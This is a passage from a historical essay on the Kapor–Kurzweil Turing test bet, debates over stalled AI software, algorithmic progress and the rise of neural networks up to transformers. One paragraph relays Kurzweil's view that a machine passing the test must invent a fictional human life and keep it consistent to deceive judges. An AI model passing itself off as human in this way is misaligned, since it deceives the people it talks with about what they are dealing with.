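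Finally, Kapor doubted that the brain is a computer. Scientists had long borrowed metaphors from the technology of their day, comparing the heart to a pump and the brain to a telephone switchboard, and he predicted that they would outgrow the computer metaphor too. The heart is a weak example, since it does pump blood. His stronger argument was that nobody had shown information processing to be enough for human thought. Hormones regulate emotion, emotion affects thought, and scientists knew very little about how the brain and the hormone system work together. So Kurzweil could only assume that human thought is "all about the bits and just the bits".

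### Kurzweil's plan for the software

Kurzweil agreed that software was the harder problem. He said in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) that far fewer people doubted the hardware than had three years earlier, and that the remaining dispute was about the software. In his statement for the bet, he repeated his hardware forecast but mostly discussed how researchers would find the right program.

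Kurzweil wanted researchers to copy the brain's methods. They would reverse-engineer each region, working out how it operates, and build machines on the same principles. Researchers already had detailed mathematical models of several dozen of the several hundred types of neuron, and had reverse-engineered about two dozen of the several hundred regions. Lloyd Watts, for example, had modelled more than a dozen regions of the auditory system. Kurzweil was encouraged that the connections within a region follow patterns, so researchers don't need to trace every one, and that a machine can do a region's job with about a thousandth of the computing that the region's neurons could theoretically perform.

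Kurzweil also expected scanners the size of blood cells to travel through the brain's capillaries within 20 to 25 years, between 2022 and 2027. He thought the plan could work without them, and Kapor complained that Kurzweil wanted to have it both ways. Either way, Kurzweil was confident that people would understand the brain's principles "well within thirty years".

Kurzweil compared the effort to understand the brain to the Human Genome Project, whose researchers sequenced most of the genome in the final year. But he conceded that they still needed to understand most of the raw data they had collected. Similarly, brain scans might improve every year without anyone being able to explain how people use language. Models of the auditory system are weak evidence about how long it would take to explain this.

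The second part of the plan was education. Like Turing with his child machine, Kurzweil believed that the brain starts with relatively little knowledge and organises itself through contact with the world. He calculated that the human genome, without its repetitions, contains about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the genes can't list them all and instead specify processes that begin partly at random and then organise themselves.

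By this estimate, the brain's initial design takes up at most 184 million bits, less than a fifth of the storage that Turing thought the imitation game would need. A compact design for a learning machine therefore plausibly exists, but the estimate doesn't show that people can find it quickly. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years, and genes work only inside cells that already have the machinery to read them.

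Once the machine had basic language skills, Kurzweil expected it to read all human literature and millions of websites. He thought it could share what it learned with other machines instantly and learn hundreds or thousands of times faster than a person. At a thousand times human speed, twenty years of education would take about a week.

Kurzweil rejected programming intelligence by hand, "link by link as in some massive expert system". If each of the 100 trillion links took only one digit, and programmers wrote a thousand digits a day as Turing did, a million programmers would need about 270 years. They would also have to know what to write, and Kurzweil believed that human intelligence depends mainly on recognising patterns, which people don't do by following logical rules.

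He didn't expect a single evolutionary algorithm to produce human-level intelligence either. He gave no separate argument for this, but it fits his view of the brain as many systems with different methods. He wanted to build "an intricate hierarchy of self-organizing systems" and take most of its design from brain research. A single search by variation and selection would have to rediscover that whole design. It would also need an automatic way to score how human a conversation is, and nobody had one in 2002.

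Kurzweil was equally sure that no set of tricks, and no method simpler than those behind human intelligence, could pass a properly designed test. That was why he took the test so seriously. He thought computers could already match people in narrow fields such as chess, where Kasparov had found Deep Blue's play indistinguishable from a human master's, but a competent judge can jump from any subject to any other. If he was wrong about what the test required, a computer could win him the bet without having human-level intelligence.

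### Kurzweil's reply to Kapor

In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) answered Kapor's objections one at a time. On embodiment, he replied that machines would also have bodies, real or virtual. He largely agreed with Kapor about emotion. He called responding appropriately to emotion the most complex thing people do, and expected this ability to be the main target of reverse engineering. He saw no reason why people could not come to understand the biological system that produces their emotions.

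Kurzweil separated what a conscious being can do, such as reflecting on itself, from whether it has inner experience. He saw nothing to stop a machine from building models of itself and of other people. This is a fair answer as far as the bet goes, because the Turing test measures only performance. But Kapor doubted that a machine without human experience could perform well enough to pass, and Kurzweil's distinction doesn't show that it could.

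Kurzweil accepted the criticism of expert systems but thought Kapor had overlooked hundreds of narrow AI programs already in use. He also denied that he was comparing the brain to an ordinary computer. The machines he had in mind would do many things at once and organise themselves, as the brain does. That reply answers an objection to the computers of 2002, but Kapor's doubt was about information processing of any kind.

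Kurzweil replied that the hormone system is far simpler than the nervous system and carries little information per second, so it adds little to the problem. He granted that thought is "not exactly bits", because the brain uses continuously varying signals under digital control. But digital machines can imitate such signals, and Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and others had shown that engineers can also use them directly, which is much more efficient.

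Kurzweil suspected that Kapor was thinking of some other ingredient that no machine could have. He believed that the scale of the nervous system was enough to explain human behaviour without such an ingredient. In his main statement he had mentioned Roger Penrose's idea that the microtubules in neurons use quantum effects. He replied that there was no evidence for this, and that engineers could also use quantum effects in machines, as they already did in transistors.

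Kurzweil agreed with what he considered Kapor's most compelling point, that most experience doesn't come from books. He answered that machines with bodies would learn by dealing with people directly and by watching people interact over the web. The two men were closer on this than their essays suggest, since both thought a machine would need something like human experience. They disagreed about whether it could get that experience in time.

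Kurzweil himself added that a computer can't be honest about its past, so it has to invent a human life and keep the story consistent, which most people would find hard. He concluded that a machine would need to be more intelligent than a human to pass.

He was willing to bet on this because he expected the next thirty years to bring as much progress as 140 years at the pace of 2002. He didn't show the calculation, but he assumed that the pace would double every decade, and the figure matches this sum:

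(10 × 2) + (10 × 4) + (10 × 8) = 140 years

This calculation applies the pace reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the pace doubles smoothly instead, the total is about 101 years. Either way, the calculation assumes that progress accelerates, which Kapor had no reason to accept.

### Claims that later evidence could test

The result of the bet won't show which man had the better argument. Kurzweil wins if any computer passes, even if its makers learned nothing from the brain. Kapor wins if none does, even if the only reason is that nobody entered a good one. Several of their claims can be tested separately:

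| Claim | Made by | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can't get the necessary tacit knowledge from text | Kapor | A machine that learned almost entirely from text discusses bodies, senses and feelings as people do |
| A smart judge who is determined to expose a computer can do so | Kapor | Such judges do no better than chance in long interviews |
| No method simpler than human intelligence can pass | Kurzweil | A machine passes a rigorous test but fails at mental tasks that most people find easy |
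| The software will come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain | Kurzweil | The first machines to converse like people owe little to brain scans or models of brain regions |

Some of Kurzweil's supporting forecasts are easier to check because they include dates or rates. He predicted that scanners the size of blood cells would exist by about 2027. According to AI Impacts, his 2005 book also said that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and researchers can measure whether that continued.

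Kapor's claims need more careful tests. He was writing about a smart judge, so a machine that fools inattentive people for five minutes doesn't refute him. A machine's failure would show that his explanation was right only if it failed on questions about human experience. A machine that forgot what the judge had typed ten minutes earlier would lose for a different reason.

Kapor's prediction that scientists will give up the brain-as-computer metaphor has no date, so it is hard to refute. Passing the test wouldn't settle whether the machine was conscious. Kurzweil himself held that every objective test for consciousness has philosophical assumptions built into it.

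## The case that AI software had stalled and needed more money, 1990–2011

Kapor and Kurzweil both thought the software would be harder than the hardware. Other sceptics went further and said AI software had barely advanced for years. They could point to neural networks and evolutionary computing, the two methods closest to Turing's child machine. Both had raised great hopes around 1990 and then disappointed people.

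Cyc, the largest attempt to write human knowledge into a computer by hand, had done no better. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 and wanted it to pass, at the very least, an unrestricted Turing test. *A.I. Gone Awry*, Kassan's 2006 article for *Skeptic* magazine, goes through the dates Lenat missed. Lenat had predicted that by 1994 Cyc would contain 30 to 50% of "consensus reality" and would be learning by reading, and that by 2001 its knowledge would be as broad and deep as a person's. In 2002 the project's website still described him as "on the threshold of success". R. V. Guha, his main co-worker, left in 1994 and said a year later that people generally viewed Cyc as a failure.

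### Why deep neural networks were hard to train

The units of a neural network usually sit in layers. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, weighted by the strengths of its connections, and passes a number to the next layer. A deep network has many layers, so its later layers can combine patterns that earlier ones have detected. The usual way to train one is backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986. The training program compares the network's output with the right answer. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate each connection's gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as the connection's strength changes. Finally, it adjusts each connection to reduce the error.

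To get the gradient for an early layer, the program multiplies together one factor for each layer in between. Most units in the networks of the 1990s turned their input into an output between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, and the slope of that curve is never more than 1/4. If the connection strengths are around 1, each layer therefore makes the gradient at least four times smaller. After ten layers the factor is at most:

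(1/4)^10 ≈ 0.000001

The first layer then receives about a millionth of the correction that the last one does. It hardly learns, so the later layers receive the more or less random patterns that it started with. Very strong connections can instead make the gradients explode. Sepp Hochreiter, then a student in Munich, analysed these effects in a 1991 thesis, and Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues published a similar analysis in 1994.

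Vanishing gradients were especially bad for language. A recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time, reuses the same connections for every word, so training it on 20 words is like training 20 layers. It could learn that one word often follows another but had trouble learning that a word at the start of a paragraph changes the meaning of one at the end. In the two-hour interviews of the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, a judge can refer back to something said thousands of words earlier.

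Researchers were also short of training examples and computing power. A network with many more connections than training examples can memorise the examples and then do badly on anything new. The standard collection of handwritten digits, which Yann LeCun and colleagues assembled in the 1990s, had 60,000 training images and was large for its time. In 2003 Bengio and colleagues trained a network to predict the next word of news stories from about 14 million words of text. Five passes through the text took 40 processors about three weeks.

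A support vector machine, in the form that Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik published in 1995, sorts examples into two classes by finding the boundary with the widest gap on either side. This problem has a single best solution, which a computer can find reliably. Training a neural network could give different results each time, depending on the random starting strengths of its connections and on settings that researchers chose by trial and error. Support vector machines did about as well on handwritten digits and were easier to train, so many researchers switched to them. In 2000, the organisers of the main neural-network conference noticed that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely than others to be accepted, Patrice Simard and colleagues at Microsoft recalled in 2003.

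Kassan thought that the networks were hopelessly small. A typical one, he wrote, had at most 64 input units and about as many in its hidden layer, although someone had predicted in 1988 that chips would have 100 million artificial neurons by the time he was writing. He calculated that a network with three layers of 64 units could have up to 17 million connections, and that the human cortex was at least 600 billion times more complicated. Such a network has only about 12,000 connections, even if all the output units connect to each other. His figure was more than a thousand times too high, so the gap between the network and the cortex is even larger than he calculated.

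Still, the best networks could do more than a typical one. The digit-reading network that LeCun and colleagues described in 1998 had 1,024 inputs and about 60,000 adjustable strengths. A commercial system based on this work read several million cheques a day.

Kassan also complained that nobody could test or repair a neural network properly. Even a grid of 8 by 8 black or white squares has 2^64 possible patterns, about 18 billion billion, which is too many to test, and an engineer who finds a mistake can't trace it to a faulty line of code. This is a serious problem for safety-critical software, but it matters less for the Turing test, because a judge tries only a tiny sample of the possible questions. Researchers can also estimate a network's error rate by testing it on examples it wasn't trained on.

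### Evolutionary computing and its plateaus

Evolutionary computing starts with a population of random candidates, such as circuit designs or short computer programs. The software scores each candidate and discards the worst. It then makes new candidates from the survivors, changing some at random (mutation) and swapping parts between others (crossover), and repeats the process. After some hundreds of rounds, or generations, the best candidates are usually far better than any in the first population. John Koza, a computer scientist who taught at Stanford University, did much to develop genetic programming, in which the candidates are programs.

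Improvement usually slows as a run goes on. In genetic programming, this is partly because of bloat, in which the programs keep getting longer without getting better. Much of the added code does nothing, like an instruction to multiply a long formula by zero and add the result. Useless code can help a program's descendants survive, because a random change to it does no harm. But the computer still has to store it and often run it, and as it accumulates, fewer changes affect what the program does.

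Some researchers hoped to avoid plateaus by giving the candidates no fixed goal, as in nature. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. He started it with a program of 80 instructions. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, which used their neighbours' code to copy themselves, followed by programs that could resist the parasites. Ray had written none of these, and they caused great excitement. But longer runs mostly produced variations on the same themes. In 1998 Mark Bedau and colleagues compared artificial systems of this kind with the fossil record and found that adaptive novelty kept growing only in the fossil record.

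A later system, Avida, helps to explain why. Chris Adami and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology began it in 1993, and it gives extra processor time to programs that perform logic operations from a set list. In a 2003 experiment by Richard Lenski and colleagues, 23 of 50 populations evolved the most complex operation when simpler ones were also rewarded, but none of 50 did when it was the only one rewarded. The search needed rewards for intermediate steps, and people had supplied them. Once a population can perform every operation on the list, it gains little from evolving new abilities.

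Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, was sceptical of this work, though he enjoyed taking part in such research himself. In *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay for the website Edge, Lanier (2000) wrote that more than a decade of research worldwide had produced some impressive isolated results but had not made software better in general. He suspected that evolution is good at improving a design but bad at finding a completely different one, and noted that it has produced feet, fins and claws but no animal with wheels. He also thought that whatever can change quickly can't change very much. For example, germs soon become resistant to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

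Koza's results are the best evidence against this verdict. By 2003 he and his colleagues had listed 36 cases in which genetic programming had matched human designers by some outside standard, such as a patent or a publishable discovery. In 21, the program had reproduced the function of a patented invention or infringed the patent, and two others were new inventions that might deserve patents. Most of the designs were electronic circuits and control systems. In 2006 a NASA mission flew an antenna that engineers had designed by evolutionary search.

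Koza also reported that his results had become more substantial each time he used about ten times as much computing. That suggests a method short of computing power, which is what Moravec had said about AI in general. But a simulator can score a circuit or an antenna automatically, while people would have to score the conversations. If judges spent five minutes on each candidate, that would take:

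1,000 candidates × 500 generations × 5 minutes = 2.5 million minutes

This is about 42,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work for one judge, and Koza often used much larger populations. The judge would also find the first thousand candidates all hopeless, with no reason to prefer one to another. More computing power solves neither problem. The sceptics therefore had a strong case against using evolutionary computing for conversation, even though the method was still advancing in engineering.

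### Lanier's complaint and Kurzweil's reply

Lanier's wider argument was that software of every kind lagged behind hardware. He thought a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years, but he called it the "Great Shame of computer science" that software did not improve nearly as fast. He even saw a reverse Moore's law, by which programs become slower and more bloated until they use up the capacity that new machines add.

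His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching. In 1990 this took about an hour. Ten years later his laptop was far faster, but he had to leave the program running overnight. He had many more files by then, and for many algorithms a problem twice as large takes much more than twice as long. Disk capacity had also grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks, which created a bottleneck. He also called software brittle, meaning that it "breaks before it bends". A small mismatch between two programs can stop both from working, so programmers have to keep old code in use and write around it, which gets harder as the programs grow.

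Lanier admitted he was not being entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved. But he saw no evidence that Moore's law would solve these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". His best examples come from office programs and operating systems, which people write line by line. A neural network is less brittle in his sense, because its knowledge is spread over many connections and a few bad ones rarely ruin the result. His argument is therefore strongest against projects like Cyc.

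Kurzweil replied in *One Half of an Argument* (2001), inviting Lanier to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He wrote that programs respond slowly because users keep asking for more functions, and that the software that lands aircraft shows a complex program need not be brittle. By his figures, $5,000 in 1985 bought a speech recognition program that knew 1,000 words and required a pause between them. In 2001, $50 bought one that knew 100,000 words and could follow continuous speech. Words per dollar had risen 10,000-fold in 16 years, though part of this came from faster computers and a bigger market.

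Kurzweil's own figures support Lanier's claim that software lags behind hardware. He said that teams of three or four people now did in a few months what a dozen or more would have needed at least a year to do 25 years earlier. From this he estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of hardware doubled about every year. Both trends are exponential, as Kurzweil said, but at those rates productivity would rise about 25-fold between 2001 and 2029, and price-performance about 270 million-fold.

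Both men's productivity figures measure how fast people write programs they already know how to write, which was not what mattered most for the bet. Kurzweil's main answer was his plan to learn the brain's methods. He also said that self-organising methods, such as neural networks and genetic algorithms, could show complex behaviour without being explicitly programmed to.

### The complexity brake

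In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked the plan to learn from the brain. They were arguing against Kurzweil's forecast that machines would far surpass human intelligence around 2045, but much of their case applies equally to the 2029 forecast. They wrote that better software would require a scientific understanding of human cognition, and that researchers were "just scraping the surface of this".

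They expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, and the more complicated their theories become. Progress in neuroscience is also irregular. Discoveries sometimes make researchers reconsider what they thought was settled, and important breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted". Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with flight, in which a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy does not show a programmer how the parts work together in the air.

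Kassan used the worm *C. elegans* as an example of this problem. It has just over 300 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and scientists had mapped them all and studied them for some 40 years. Yet when he wrote, nobody had made a working computer model of its nervous system. The human cortex has about 100 million times as many neurons.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out the argument step by step. Allen and Greaves consider getting the software by understanding the brain in detail, by copying it, or by building something equivalent from scratch. They reject the last because AI research seemed far from the goal and did not seem to be speeding up. AI Impacts found too little evidence in the article to judge this, since nobody had comparable measures of how far researchers had come and how far they had to go. This rejection is also the weakest step when the argument is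 applied to the bet, because a machine that converses may not need to work as people do, just as engineers built aeroplanes long before anyone could simulate a bird. Breakthroughs can also come earlier than predicted, as well as later.

Allen and Greaves had said that exponential "laws" of progress work until they don't. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book. He compared his law to thermodynamics, in which nobody can predict the path of a single particle but the gas as a whole behaves very regularly. The analogy suits computer prices, which depend on thousands of products and projects. If AI software is missing only a few important ideas, the analogy fits it less well, because there is little to average over. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that mostly sides with Allen, quotes both sides at length.

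He also took Allen to be saying that every circuit in the brain could be unique, and repeated his old argument that the genome is too small for that. He thought the cortex consists of about a billion pattern recognisers, with much repetition. He added that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions. This is a good reply to Allen and Greaves, though it makes his own plan look less necessary than it did in 2002.

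### Measurements of algorithmic progress

Some software is much easier to measure, and there the claim that it had stalled was simply wrong. In December 2010 the US president's science advisers, known as PCAST, published the best-known figures. PCAST's *Designing a Digital Future* cites the mathematician Martin Grötschel on linear programming, a method for finding the best plan, such as the cheapest production schedule, within a set of limits. One such planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Since 82 years is about 43 million minutes, the total improvement divides into:

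1,000 (faster computers) × 43,000 (better algorithms) = 43 million

Over these 15 years, hardware speed doubled about every 18 months and algorithm efficiency about every 12. But this was a single problem, and the gain may be unusually large. *Algorithms outpace Moore's law for AI* (2018), a blog post, quotes similar figures from Dimitris Bertsimas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a harder class of problems, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Between 1991 and 2013, better algorithms made the programs that solve these problems 580,000 times faster, while supercomputer hardware improved 320,000-fold. The two contributed almost equally, with about 19 doublings from algorithms and 18 from hardware.

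In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace looked at a wider range: logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and similar planning problems, and machine learning. The data were noisy, but Grace concluded that better algorithms had typically contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, and that most of the improvement was gradual. Chess programs, for example, had gained about 50 points a year on the standard rating scale over four decades, roughly half of it due to hardware.

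These figures refute Kassan's statement that Moore's law "doesn't apply to software", at least as a claim about speed of improvement. Lanier's complaint holds up better, because progress in solving a well-defined problem does not show that people are getting closer to a program for open conversation, where nobody can write down the right answer. PCAST's report acknowledged that improvements in speech recognition and translation were hard to quantify, according to StorageMojo's *Will algorithms leap Moore's wall* (2011). Edward Lazowska, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed but thought the progress there was just as real, according to the Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011). He pointed to recent advances in language understanding and computer vision.

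### Advances in neural networks that few people noticed

Research on neural networks had continued, and some of it dealt with the problems that had put people off. In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory, or LSTM, a recurrent network with memory cells. Each cell multiplies its contents by exactly 1 when it passes them to the next step. A gradient can go through a thousand such steps without shrinking, whereas multiplying it by 1/4 ten times reduces it to about a millionth of its size. Other units, called gates, learn when to write to a cell and when to use its contents. The network could connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. In 2009 LSTM networks won several international contests in reading connected handwriting.

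Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh found a way around the problem for deep networks in 2006. They trained a deep belief network one layer at a time. The first layer learned to model the images without labels, the next learned patterns in the first layer's output, and so on. They then adjusted the whole network together. By that point the early layers already detected something useful, so they didn't depend on a tiny gradient to get started. The network had about 1.7 million connections and misread 1.25% of the standard test digits, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine. The improvement was small, but it made deep networks respectable again among a group of researchers.

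Faster machines then mattered at least as much as the new training method. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng used graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once, to train a deep belief network with 100 million adjustable connection strengths in about a day instead of several weeks. In 2010 Dan Cireşan, Schmidhuber and colleagues went back to ordinary backpropagation, using graphics chips to train a network with five hidden layers and 12 million connections on many slightly distorted copies of the training images. It misread only 0.35% of the digits.

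The sceptics were right that neural networks had delivered little since the early 1990s, but the method had not reached its limit. A training algorithm from the 1980s worked very well once researchers had enough computing power and examples. Moravec's explanation, that slow computers were holding AI back, fits this case better than McCarthy's view that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. This was hard to see at the time because reading digits is very different from holding a conversation. The chatbots that entered prize contests in those years still relied largely on replies that people had written in advance.

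### Money after the AI booms

AI researchers had also often been short of money. Muehlhauser describes the funding cuts that followed the early optimism. In 1966 an advisory committee found that computers could not translate general scientific text and would not be able to soon, and the US government cancelled all its funding for machine translation. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks have severe limits, and money for research on them soon "dwindled to almost nothing". Around 1973 the American military research agency DARPA reduced its AI funding, and the British government, after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill, stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities.

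Historians disagree about whether the 1970s were a lean time. Nils Nilsson called the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because governments and companies were paying for useful applications. By 1986 an expert system that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. But much of the funding went to narrow programs, and investors lost interest when the expert-system companies failed.

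It is hard to say how much a lack of money held back progress, because funders usually cut support after researchers had failed to deliver. The case for blaming the cuts is strongest for neural networks, because funders lost interest in the whole approach even though Minsky and Papert's proofs concerned only simple networks.

People who wanted to build a general intelligence were still working on a small scale in 2010. In *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that his open-source project, OpenCog, seemed to have enough money to employ a handful of people full-time for the next couple of years. His group had built about 40% of the design, mostly choosing parts that suited a company's commercial projects. Goertzel found this frustrating, though it had given the group time to think the design through.

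### The survey at the AGI-09 conference

In March 2009 Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence, when a computer would pass a Turing test and what difference money would make. They first described the results in a magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). Eleven respondents worked or studied at universities, including six doctoral students and four faculty members. The others included leaders of independent AI groups, researchers at companies and a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

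AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports the median dates by which respondents thought a computer would have passed the test: 2020 with a 10% chance, 2040 with a 50% chance and 2075 with a 90% chance. A straight line between the first two dates gives a probability of about 28% by the bet's 2029 deadline, so at even odds the median respondent would have done better to back Kapor.

The AGI-09 respondents were probably more optimistic than most AI researchers. Goertzel and colleagues mention a 2006 poll, taken at a conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, that asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those who answered, 41% said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. The AGI-09 respondents may also have had different tests in mind. When some of them asked which Turing test the question meant, the interviewers suggested a one-hour version, because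 a chatbot might pass a five-minute test with tricks.

The respondents were not especially hopeful about neural networks or evolutionary learning. The questionnaire listed both as possible routes to human-level AI, along with methods such as probability theory and large hand-coded stores of knowledge. Probability theory got the most support of any single technique, but no technique had strong support from more than a few people. A clear majority preferred to combine several. Even among people who expected human-level AI within decades, few thought that neural networks alone would get there.

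The funding question was how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. Because of a typing error, some respondents read $1 billion instead. Most respondents moved their dates by only a few years. In the journal version of the study, *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) concluded that experts were sceptical about massive funding, especially if it went to only a few approaches.

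Many of them believed that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a small number of capable people. Some thought a large increase in funding would slow the field, because scholars would spend their time on administration and getting rich, and the dominant school would suppress dissent. Several pointed to well-funded projects that had followed a single approach and failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation. They wanted modest grants for many different groups instead.

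Goertzel and colleagues thought these doubts were sincere, because the respondents would gain most from extra funding. That is reasonable, but small groups with unusual ideas also had reason to fear that $100 billion a year would go to others. The survey had only 21 respondents and its question named two different sums, so it can't show precisely how much difference they expected money to make.

Their reasons mostly come from doubt that money can buy ideas. McCarthy expressed the same doubt in 1977, when he said AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that the Einsteins had to come first. A government that hires more researchers can't know that one of them will have the missing idea.

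Buying computing power is more predictable. In 2008 Roadrunner, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, became the first to perform 10^15 operations a second, at a cost of roughly $100 million. At that price one year of the imagined budget would have bought:

$100 billion ÷ $100 million × 10^15 = 10^18 operations per second

This matches Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimate for simulating a brain with realistic nerve pulses, and is 50 times Kurzweil's 2001 estimate for the brain. Nobody could have built and powered a thousand such machines within a year, but much smaller purchases would have given AI researchers far more computing power than they had.

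Extra machines would have brought a pass closer only if researchers had a method that could make good use of them. Someone who thought the main ideas were still missing would have expected little benefit. The digit experiments of 2009 and 2010 gave some reason to think neural networks were such a method, but nobody had yet shown that a much larger network could learn to hold a conversation.

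## How neural networks learned to hold a conversation, 2012–2022

In 2012 a neural network won an image-recognition contest by such a wide margin that researchers across AI took up the method. Ten years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, a neural network that could chat fluently about almost any subject. Most of the progress in between came from training much larger networks on much more text, but researchers first had to find a design that could learn efficiently from so much text.

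### AlexNet

The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million images people had sorted by hand into about 22,000 categories. The yearly contest used 1,000 of these categories and about 1.2 million training images, twenty times as many as the standard collection of handwritten digits. Each program could make five guesses per photograph. The 2012 winner was AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. AlexNet's five guesses were all wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, according to Marovi AI's *ImageNet Classification with Deep CNNs*.

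AlexNet had eight layers and about 60 million adjustable connection strengths. Krizhevsky trained it with ordinary backpropagation, which, according to TechSpot, was decades old. Earlier researchers had lacked enough data and computing power. Krizhevsky used two Nvidia graphics cards in a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, and spent a year adjusting and retraining the network, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. A full training run took five or six days.

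Two technical changes also helped. AlexNet's units passed on positive inputs unchanged and turned negative inputs into zero. The slope for positive inputs was therefore 1, so gradients shrank much less on their way back to the early layers than in networks that used the older S-shaped curve. Dropout, which switched off half the units in some layers at random during training, made it harder for the network to memorise individual photographs.

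The University of Toronto's *Neural net behind Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize to be preserved* says that very few machine-learning researchers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards. The change was a little less sudden than that, since several companies were already using deep networks to recognise speech. AlexNet's makers also reported that they could expect better results simply by waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets, which was the more important finding for anyone who thought the method had reached its limit.

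### The first learned chatbots

AlexNet only had to choose among 1,000 labels, while a chatbot has to compose a reply of any length. In 2014 Sutskever and two colleagues at Google found a way to generate translations of any length using two LSTM networks. The first, the encoder, reads a sentence one word at a time and produces a long list of numbers that summarises it. The second, the decoder, starts from this list and writes the translation one word at a time, taking each word it writes as its next input. As *Recent advances in conversational NLP* (2019) explains, chatbot builders could use the same design by treating a reply as a "translation" of the user's message.

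In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained such a network on 62 million sentences from film subtitles, and it learned to predict each sentence from the one before. Subtitles don't show who is speaking, so Vinyals and Le treated every line as a reply to the previous line. They wrote no rules for conversation and supplied no table of facts. Their network was one of several early learned chatbots, as other researchers trained networks on short online exchanges in the same year.

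The network correctly answered that a cat has a tail and can't fly, but it also answered that a spider has three legs and that ten minus two is seventy-two. Vinyals and Le compared it with Cleverbot, a popular older chatbot, on 200 questions. Four people judged each pair of answers, and a result counted if at least three agreed. The judges preferred the neural network's answer on 97 questions and Cleverbot's on 60, with 20 ties and 23 disagreements.

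The network handled single questions better than longer conversations, because its worst fault was inconsistency. It said it was a lawyer when someone asked about its job, and a doctor when they asked what it did. This is unsurprising, since it had learned from the lines of thousands of film characters. Vinyals and Le thought the lack of a coherent personality would make it hard for their system to pass the Turing test. They also pointed out that people talk to exchange information over a whole conversation, whereas they had trained the network only to predict the next line.

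### Attention in place of step-by-step memory

A recurrent network such as an LSTM has to finish processing one word before it can start on the next. This wastes most of the power of graphics chips, which are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network that drops the step-by-step memory and compares all the words in a text with one another directly. Earlier researchers had added this operation, called attention, to recurrent networks, but very few had tried to do without the recurrent part.

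Take the sentence "Rex ate before he slept", and suppose that the network has read as far as "he". To predict what comes next, it helps to connect "he" with "Rex". The network represents each word as a list of numbers, and from this list it calculates three others:

- a query, which describes what kind of word would be relevant to this one
- a key, which the network compares with other words' queries
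- a value, which holds the information that the word can pass on.

In this invented example, each query and key has four numbers, and the query for "he" is (2, 2, 0, 0). To compare it with a key, the network multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. For "Rex", whose key is (2, 1, 0, 1), that gives:

(2 × 2) + (2 × 1) + (0 × 0) + (0 × 1) = 6

It then divides each score by the square root of the length of the list, which is 2 here, so that long lists don't produce very large scores. Finally, it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results, which turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

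| Word | Key | Match with query | Score | e^score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rex | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.76 | (10, 0) |
| ate | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.10 | (0, 10) |
| before | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 | (0, 0) |
| he | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.10 | (2, 0) |

The output for "he" is the average of the values, using these weights:

0.76 × (10, 0) + 0.10 × (0, 10) + 0.04 × (0, 0) + 0.10 × (2, 0) = (7.8, 1.0)

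If the first number in each value stood for "animal" and the second for "action", the network would now represent "he" as something that is probably an animal. In a real transformer the numbers rarely have such tidy meanings. The network learns how to calculate queries, keys and values through backpropagation, so nobody chooses what each number means.

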